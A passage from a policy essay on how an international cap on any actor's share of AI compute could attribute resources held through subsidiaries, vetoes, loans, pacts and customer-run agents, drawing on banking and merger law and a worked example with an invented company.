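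Buyers of company shares also cluster just below thresholds. Many countries, including Britain, require a buyer whose stake crosses a threshold, usually 30%, to bid for the rest of the shares. Lee, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Does Mandatory Bid Rule Discourage Acquisitions above the Threshold?*, tested whether buyers' stakes clustered just below that threshold. They found no significant clustering before countries adopted the rule (p = 0.179) and clear clustering afterwards (p < 0.001). Matched deals in the United States and South Korea, which lack the rule, showed no clear sign of it. But the average stake fell by only 2.8 percentage points, and buyers were no less likely to cross the threshold, so most of them do not seem to have changed their plans because of the rule.

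That is only mildly reassuring for a power cap, because the few largest actors it has to restrain have the most to gain from rearranging theirs. Setting the line too high also causes problems. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) studied an abrupt rise in the American merger threshold. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply.

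An actor can also change the form of a deal instead of its size. In a March 2026 letter, two American senators suggested that Nvidia might have arranged its deal with Groq, a maker of AI chips, to avoid merger review. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and agreed to hire its key staff, but did not buy its shares or assets. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) discusses the American rule against such avoidance. Under that rule, the agencies must disregard any device whose purpose is to escape filing and look at the substance of the deal. A power cap should have a similar clause, but only as a supplement to the main test, because purpose is hard to prove.

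### The Federal Reserve's sliding scale

The US Federal Reserve, which supervises companies that control banks, combines the two approaches. By law, a company controls a bank if it holds at least 25% of any class of voting shares or can choose most of the directors. In 1970 Congress added a third test, "controlling influence", because investors could direct a bank without meeting either of the first two. For decades, investors holding between 5% and 25% had to work out from scattered decisions and policy statements whether they had a controlling influence.

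The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) replaced much of this guesswork with published presumptions. The more votes an investor has, the fewer other ties it can have before the Fed presumes control. The table condenses the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021). Each row adds to the ones above it.

| Share of votes | Any one of these ties leads to a presumption of control |
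|---|---|
| 5% or more | A quarter of the board; a veto over major decisions; the chief executive or two senior managers; business worth 10% of the company's revenue or expenses |
| 10% or more | Over a quarter of a committee that can bind the company; business worth 5%, or on terms better or worse than the market's |
| 15% or more | The chair of the board; one senior manager; business worth 2% |
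| 25% or more | No other tie needed |

Regardless of an investor's share of the votes, the Fed also presumes that it controls a company if it runs the company under a management contract, holds a third of the company's total equity, or includes the company in its own accounts. The Fed presumes that an investor with less than 10% of the votes and none of the listed ties does not have control.

Suppose a cloud company has 9% of an AI developer's votes and sells it compute worth 6% of its expenses. Under its scale, the Fed would not presume that the company controls the developer, but it would if the company had 10% of the votes. A leading developer spends so much on compute that the presumption would probably apply to its main supplier at only 5% of the votes. A supplier without votes would fall outside the scale, although the Fed can still act on a relationship that is hard to replace and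 necessary for core functions.

The Fed had first proposed to count business that was important to either company. It decided not to count business that was important only to the investor after commenters pointed out that a contract may matter greatly to the investor but little to the other company. Such a contract gives the investor a reason to interfere in the other company but no power to do so.

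Other commenters thought the thresholds were too low and feared they would discourage banks from investing in start-ups. The Fed kept nearly all of them because it considered them consistent with its past practice. It has long read "controlling influence" broadly, and cites a court's view that control requires only "the mere potential for manipulation" of a bank. That is too low a bar for adding a whole company's compute to someone's total, but an authority enforcing a power cap could still use a similar scale to decide when to require an explanation from an investor.

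Formal proceedings are rare, according to the law firm Goodwin (2020), because investors treat the presumptions as firm limits and structure their deals to stay within them. Some will therefore probably stop at 4.9%, 9.9% or 14.9%. But they gain less by doing so than they would under a single threshold, because an investor at 14.9% still has to do without vetoes and keep its business with the company small.

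### The Akzo presumption

European competition law uses a much simpler presumption. The European Commission can fine a parent company for its subsidiary's price-fixing if the parent had decisive influence over the subsidiary. Since the *Akzo Nobel* judgment of 2009, the Commission has had to prove only that the parent owned all the shares. According to the National Law Review, the parent must then show that the subsidiary acted independently. The law firm Shearman & Sterling notes that the presumption has also applied at 96% ownership. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The ECJ Expands the Presumption of Decisive Influence* (2021) describes how the court extended the presumption to Goldman Sachs, which held all the votes in a cable maker but not all the shares.

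Very few parents have rebutted the presumption. Another article in the National Law Review describes an apparent success by Portielje, which held nearly all the capital of the removals firm Gosselin. The EU's General Court accepted that Portielje did not direct Gosselin, but the Court of Justice reversed that judgment in 2013. *The Akzo presumption; rebuttable in theory, but conclusive in practice?* (2018), a dissertation, treats the difficulty of rebutting the presumption as the most controversial part of the doctrine.

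A sole owner can usually replace the directors whenever it likes, so the rarity of rebuttals doesn't show that the presumption is unfair. Macfarlanes' *Parental liability* describes a British judgment in which the presumption did not apply to a seller that had promised a competition authority to run a business separately until the sale. An outside body could enforce that promise. Under a power cap, a parent with all the votes should have to show an equally enforceable limit on its control, because a subsidiary's past independence is weak evidence of what its owner could order in the future.

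### The cost of each mistake

How sure should an authority be before it adds a company to someone's total? Let p be the probability that the company is a proxy, M the harm from missing a real proxy, and W the harm from charging an independent company's resources to someone else. Adding the company does less harm on average if

p × M > (1 − p) × W

which is the same as

p > W / (M + W)

If wrongly treating an independent party as a proxy is as harmful as missing a real proxy, the authority should treat a party as a proxy when the probability that it is one exceeds 50%. If missing a proxy is four times as harmful, the threshold falls to 20%.

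Much depends on how long each mistake lasts. The figures below are invented, and assume that both mistakes do the same harm per year.

| Situation | Years a missed proxy goes uncorrected | Years a wrong charge lasts | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes are easy to correct | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Permanent cap, missed proxy becomes entrenched | 20 | 2 | 9% |
| Permanent cap, both mistakes become entrenched | 20 | 20 | 50% |

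A cap meant to last forever therefore justifies acting on weaker evidence, but only if wrong charges remain easier to correct than missed proxies. They may not be, because a company forced to sell its data centres can't easily get them back after winning an appeal, and a permanent authority can repeat the same error for decades.

Acting at 9% also means that ten out of eleven companies right at that threshold are independent. Forcing a sale at that error rate would be intolerable, but it is much easier to defend requiring the suspected principal to open its records and stop buying chips for a few months. The authority should therefore require little evidence for a temporary freeze and much more for a sale.

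This suggests dividing the burden of proof. The authority should first have to prove a simple fact, such as one of the ties on a scale like the Fed's. The burden should then pass to the suspected principal, which has the contracts and messages that could show whether it is in control. Since nobody can prove that they have never given an order, the authority should say in advance what evidence would be enough, such as several years in which the company served the principal's rivals and raised money elsewhere. Allies with military secrets could show their evidence to inspectors in private.

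Many disputes over whether to count an ally or proxy don't need to be resolved, because the answer wouldn't change whether the actor exceeds the threshold. If a company has 2% of the world's compute and its suspected principal has 10%, the principal is far below a 25% cap even if the company's share is added to its own.

### Recounts and old ties

Suppose an actor has 22% of the world's compute, and its stock doubles every year while everyone else's grows by half. It would cross a 25% cap after about seven months. An annual count would reveal this five months later, and a quarterly count two months later. For a resource that grows this fast, quarterly counts seem a reasonable minimum, with advance approval for very large purchases. Some counts should also be unannounced, so that nobody can temporarily move chips elsewhere to avoid having them counted.

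Cutting a tie shouldn't remove it from the count immediately. If a company controlled a bank through its votes or its choice of directors within the past two years and still holds 15% of the votes, the Fed presumes that it remains in control, unless an unaffiliated buyer now holds a majority of every class of voting shares. A newcomer with 15% and no other ties isn't presumed to be in control. The Fed cites a 1943 judgment which held that long-standing influences "are not severed instantaneously, sharply and completely". Under an older provision, which Congress removed in 1996, a seller was presumed to keep control if the buyer owed it money or the two shared certain directors or officers.

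When a rule covers only a fixed period, people can wait until it ends. A compulsory takeover offer must usually match the price the buyer recently paid, but in Germany, for example, only prices paid in the previous six months count. In *How does the Mandatory Bid Rule Reshape Corporate Acquisition Deals?*, Gam, Kim and Lee (2026) found that the time between a buyer's successive deals for the same company grew by about 75% after countries adopted such rules. Among purchases made in stages, the chance that a buyer waited out the period and then crossed the threshold on cheaper terms rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. This effect was weaker where the period was longer than about 180 days.

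The study concerns prices, so it can't show how long control survives a sale. But it suggests that a look-back of a few months would mostly lead actors to wait until it had passed. Two years seems a better starting point. An option to buy the company back should count for as long as it lasts.

### Crossing the cap because a rival shrank

An actor can exceed a cap on its share of power without buying anything. Suppose it has 24 of the world's 100 units of compute and a rival loses 8 units in a fire. The actor's share rises to 24/92, or about 26%. The Fed declined to make its presumptions depend on who else owns shares, partly because an investor could then trigger one "without any action of its own".

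A power cap can't avoid the problem so easily, because a share depends on everyone else's holdings. The excess still matters, since the actor has become stronger relative to its rivals. The actor should therefore face no penalty, but it should be forbidden to grow. In the example, its share falls back to 25% once the others have grown from 68 units to 72, which takes about seven weeks if they grow by half each year. If they aren't growing, a freeze alone will never work, and the actor must eventually give up about 1.3 units. An actor that caused the rival's loss should not get this leniency.

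Banking again offers a rough guide to how long the cure period should be. In 2026 American regulators gave small banks four quarters, up from two, to return to compliance with a simplified capital rule, according to Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (April 2026)* (2026). A company that receives a preliminary finding of control from the Fed has 30 days to contest it, apply for approval or submit a plan to end the tie.

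A power cap could likewise allow 30 days for a reply and up to a year to fix an accidental breach. An independent manager should run the excess in the meantime, because a year is a long time to leave dangerous capacity with an actor that is over the limit. An actor that deliberately bought its way over the limit should lose the use of the excess at once. The rule should state these deadlines in advance. A court sent back the FCC's first decision against DISH's bidders because they had no warning that they would get no chance to fix their contracts.

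### What the authority must publish

Outsiders can't check a count from a list of names and verdicts. The authority should publish at least:

- the world total, the date of the count, and the range of uncertainty
- each large actor's total, with the exact stake in every company it includes and the fraction of that company's resources it adds
- the presumption behind each disputed entry, and why the authority accepted or rejected the evidence against it
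- every waiver, exemption and deadline for curing a breach

Exact stakes matter because a broad range can hide whether an actor has crossed a threshold. Open Ownership's *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* explains that Britain's public register of company owners gives holdings only as 25–50%, 50–75% or 75–100%. Suppose an actor has 17% of the world's compute and a stake in the lowest range in a company with another 20%. Its total under proportional attribution could be from 22% to 27%. The register also contains duplicates, each of which could make one holder look like two in a count of power. Open Ownership cut the number of company records by 10% and person records by 5% by matching identifiers.

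The public should be able to comment on the rules before they take effect. Manatt's *Passive-Aggressive* reports that when the Fed proposed its presumptions in 2019, its vice chair, Randal Quarles, said public comment would "improve their content and consistency". Some evidence, such as contract prices or the location of military computers, will have to stay secret, but auditors chosen by several rival parties could check that it supports the published figures. With exact stakes, researchers could test whether owners are clustering just below one of the cap's thresholds, using the same bunching tests that Lee and colleagues ran on takeovers.

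## A complete count, worked with numbers

Suppose a treaty caps every company at 25% of the world's compute, and an invented company called Alder reports that it owns 14%. By Epoch AI's estimate of all the chips sold by the end of 2025, each percentage point is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and a company at the cap would own about as much compute as Google.

Alder also has ties to four other companies and to its own customers:

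- Birch has 5 points. Alder owns 60% of it and has 60% of the votes.
- Cedar has 8 points. Alder owns 30% of it and can veto its budget.
- Dogwood has 3 points. Alder owns none of it, but lent it the money for its chips and holds an option to buy it.
- Elm has 12 points and is independent. Under a pact, Alder and Elm supply each other with spare compute and vote the same way in any company where both hold shares.
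- Customers run Alder's models as agents on 10 points of their own machines. On 4 of those points, Alder could redirect the agents to its own ends before the customers could stop it.

### Six totals for one company

| Rule | Own | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood | Elm | Agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership | 14 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Proportional ownership | 14 | 3 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19.4 |
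| Control | 14 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Control and concerted partners | 14 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 42 |
| The same, plus agents Alder can redirect | 14 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 46 |
| The same, plus all its agents | 14 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 52 |

Alder stays within the cap if only ownership counts and exceeds it under every other rule. The two ownership totals are close by coincidence, because proportional ownership counts 2 points less for Birch and 2.4 points more for Cedar. The similarity between the totals is therefore no evidence that either is right.

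The rise from 19 to 30 depends on two judgements. One is that a veto over the budget gives Alder control of Cedar. EU merger law supports this at least in part. According to guidance in the European Commission's *EU Competition Law* (2014), a collection of its merger rules, a single veto of this kind can be enough for joint control, even if the investor never uses it, because the budget determines what the company can invest in.

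The other judgement, that Alder controls Dogwood, is harder to defend under EU law. An option to buy a company doesn't give control by itself under that law unless a binding agreement commits the holder to exercise it soon. An option combined with other ties, such as Alder's loan, can give control only in exceptional cases. The FCC's approach to small bidders is stricter. As Millett explains, if a bidder's debts and its right to sell itself to an investor effectively force a sale, the FCC treats the investor as in control from the time of the auction rather than the sale. Alder's option is a right to buy, but the loan could put Dogwood under similar pressure to sell.

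Elm's 12 points count because the pact is an explicit agreement to coordinate. Neither company leads the other, so the authority should count the bloc's total toward both. Elm would then also be far over the cap, even though it has only 12 points of its own.

For the agents, 46 is a better total than 52, because Alder has no way to use the other 6 points.

### Cedar's other owners

Suppose a company called Fir owns the other 70% of Cedar but can't pass a budget without Alder's consent. If Cedar's compute counts in full toward every controller, the same 8 points appear in both Alder's and Fir's totals. The overlap is tolerable, but counting all 8 points toward Alder overstates its control, because it can't direct Cedar's chips without Fir.

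Rules written for other purposes give several alternatives. The table keeps the rest of Alder's control count at 22.

| Treatment of Cedar | Points added | Alder's control count |
|---|---|---|
| In full to every controller | 8 | 30 |
| Equal split between two controllers | 4 | 26 |
| Equal split among three controllers | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| By ownership share | 2.4 | 24.4 |
| Nothing, if Alder alone has a veto and no one has a majority | 0 | 22 |

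The equal splits come from the EU's merger rules, under which the European Commission reviews a merger only if the companies' turnover is large enough. The rules divide a joint venture's turnover equally among its controllers, whatever their stakes. The ownership share comes from carbon accounting. Deloitte's *2.3 Control Approach* describes a standard under which a company reports all the emissions of an operation it controls alone, but only its ownership share of the emissions of one it controls jointly.

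The zero also comes from the EU's turnover rule. If thousands of small investors held the other 70% of Cedar, Alder would have the only veto. EU law treats that as control, but the turnover rule normally leaves such a company out because, the Commission says, turnover criteria must be precise enough for everyone to verify easily. The rule would work badly for a power cap. If Fir sold its shares to small investors, Alder's total would fall from 26 to 22, even though its influence over Cedar would probably grow.

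By contrast, the FCC's rule for limits on radio spectrum in the United States, *47 C.F.R. § 20.22*, multiplies stakes along a chain of companies but treats any link above 50%, or with actual control, as 100%. It also counts non-controlling stakes of 10% or more, so Alder's 30% stake would bring Cedar into Alder's count even without the veto.

An equal split can also make one company's total depend on another's choices. Suppose Fir has 18 points of its own, and half of Cedar's points bring it to 22. If Alder gives up its veto to comply with the cap, Fir becomes Cedar's sole controller and rises to 26, which puts Fir over the cap.

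Unless a contract divides Cedar's chips between its owners, an equal split seems fairer than the full 8 points when the authority is deciding whether to force a sale. The full count is still useful as a reason to investigate. The difference between 24.4 and 26 deserves little weight in any case, because estimates of a large company's share are less precise than that. The choice doesn't affect the verdict while the pact with Elm lasts, because Alder's total including redirectable agents is 40.4 even with only 2.4 points for Cedar.

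### Duplicates and mixed methods

The authority also has to check that no chip is counted twice in Alder's own total. The agents are a likely source of duplicates, because so much AI compute is rented. If Alder's customers rented 1 of the 4 redirectable points from Alder, those chips would already be among its 14, and the total would be 45 instead of 46. The same correction would apply if Elm were one of the customers.

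Alder shouldn't be able to choose a different method for each company. Otherwise, it could count Birch by proportional ownership, which adds 3, and Cedar by majority ownership, which adds nothing, for a total of 17, lower than under any of the six rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on carbon reporting similarly requires a parent and all its subsidiaries to use the same approach. A power cap also needs the same method for every actor, or rivals' totals won't be comparable.

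### What Alder could do to comply

If the authority counts only control, Alder has to lose 5 points. Giving up the veto over Cedar is enough, but giving up the option on Dogwood is not. If the authority also counts Elm and the redirectable agents, Alder has to lose much more.

| Change | Control count | Count with Elm and redirectable agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 46 |
| Give up the veto over Cedar | 22 | 38 |
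| Give up the option on Dogwood | 27 | 43 |
| End the pact with Elm | 30 | 34 |
| Let customers block updates to their agents | 30 | 42 |
| Give up the veto and end the pact | 22 | 26 |
| All four changes | 19 | 19 |

On the fuller count, Alder must either end the pact or sell chips or shares to comply, because the other three changes together bring it down only to 31. Ending the pact and giving up the veto would still leave it 1 point over the limit, so it would also have to make another of the changes or sell a point of its own compute.

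These figures assume that each change is real. Giving up the veto reduces Alder's power if Fir can then pass a budget that Alder dislikes, but it changes little if Alder receives a veto over chip purchases instead. DISH's revised contracts had fewer vetoes than the originals, even though they added one over leasing. According to Millett, the FCC looked at how much the remaining vetoes mattered rather than how many there were, and the court agreed.

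Even if Alder really gave up its veto, the count shouldn't drop to 22 at once. Alder would still own 30% of Cedar, so a formula that adds the owned fraction of companies an actor doesn't control would give 24.4. Under a two-year look-back like the one the Federal Reserve applies to former controllers, Cedar would still count in full unless Alder also cut its votes below 15%.

Cancelling the option on Dogwood may not reduce Alder's control over it. If Dogwood can't repay the loan and nobody else will lend to it, Alder can probably still buy it or tell it what to do. The 3 points should be subtracted from Alder's total only when Dogwood has found other lenders without a guarantee from Alder.

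The pact with Elm has two parts, and ending one isn't enough if the companies keep coordinating through the other. The best evidence of a real break is competition between them for the same chips and customers. If they cancel the pact but their bidding systems still behave identically, the American futures rule on identical strategies might not help. That rule adds positions only in proportion to ownership, as Willkie's *CFTC Finalizes Position Aggregation Rules* (2016) explains, and Alder owns no part of Elm. The authority would have to show that the old understanding had continued.

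The pact can also undo another concession. Suppose Elm owns 25% of Cedar and Fir owns only 45%. Alder and Elm together then have 55% of Cedar's votes, so giving up Alder's veto would change nothing while the pact lasted. The authority should therefore check for voting majorities again after it adds partners to a bloc.

Letting customers block updates removes the last 4 points only if they can test an update or cut off the agent in time.

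### If Alder and Elm are states

Now suppose Alder and Elm are allied states, the pact is a defence treaty, and the cap applies to governments. Alder's government has the same stakes in Birch and Cedar and the same hold over Dogwood. The largest change is that the treaty alone no longer adds Elm's compute to Alder's total.

| Elm's position | Points added for Elm | Alder's total, with redirectable agents |
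|---|---|---|
| It has only promised to help defend Alder | 0 | 34 |
| It has put 4 points into a shared cluster under Alder's command | 4 | 38 |
| Its government can't refuse Alder's orders | 12 | 46 |

Elm's total also changes. The whole bloc would count toward the total of a company that joined the pact as an equal, but a state that can't direct its ally's compute should count only what it commands.

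The steps for companies need adjusting too, because every government has some power over the businesses in its territory. Under the merger guidance in the Official Journal of the European Union (2008), a state's powers as a public authority do not count as control if they only protect the public interest and neither aim at nor lead to decisive influence over the company. A safety rule for data centres would therefore add nothing to Alder's total, but a right to choose Cedar's managers could add to it.

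Under the same guidance, two companies owned by one state can count as separate businesses if each makes its own decisions. That is too generous for a power cap, because a government that owns both companies can usually replace their boards. If Elm's 12 points belonged to three state-owned companies, all 12 should count toward Elm.

The redirection test stays the same. If Elm's ministries run 2 of the 4 points on which Alder can redirect agents, those 2 count toward Alder even if the treaty adds no points. But if Elm can't refuse Alder, those 2 are already included in Elm's 12 points, so Alder's total is 44 instead of 46.

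### The procedure in order

The authority should work through the steps below using one method for every actor.

| Step | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the world total, the date, and whether owned and rented compute both count. | A company lowers its share just by leasing chips instead of buying them. |
| 2. List the compute that the actor owns or uses. | Chips in storage appear in nobody's total. |
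| 3. Follow voting majorities through every chain of companies. | A small share sale removes a whole company from the total, but the same people still choose its board. |
| 4. Look for control through vetoes, contracts and supply. | A company counts in full toward an investor whose wishes it regularly defies. |
| 5. Look behind loans, options and nominees. | A supposedly independent company never deals with its backer's rivals, even when they offer more. |
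| 6. Add partners that act under an agreement, and allied resources that the actor commands. Then repeat steps 3 to 5 with the partners' votes included. | Two companies cancel a pact but still avoid bidding against each other, or a weak state breaks the cap because of a treaty alone. |
| 7. Add the resources of agents that the actor can redirect. | A developer's total rises with every new customer, including those whose machines it can't reach. |
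| 8. Remove duplicates within each actor's total, and record any overlap between actors. | An actor's total is larger than the combined capacity of all the machines on its list. |
| 9. Compare the total with the cap and publish the range and the disputed entries. | Outsiders can't reproduce the figure, or the authority orders a sale over a difference smaller than the measurement error. |
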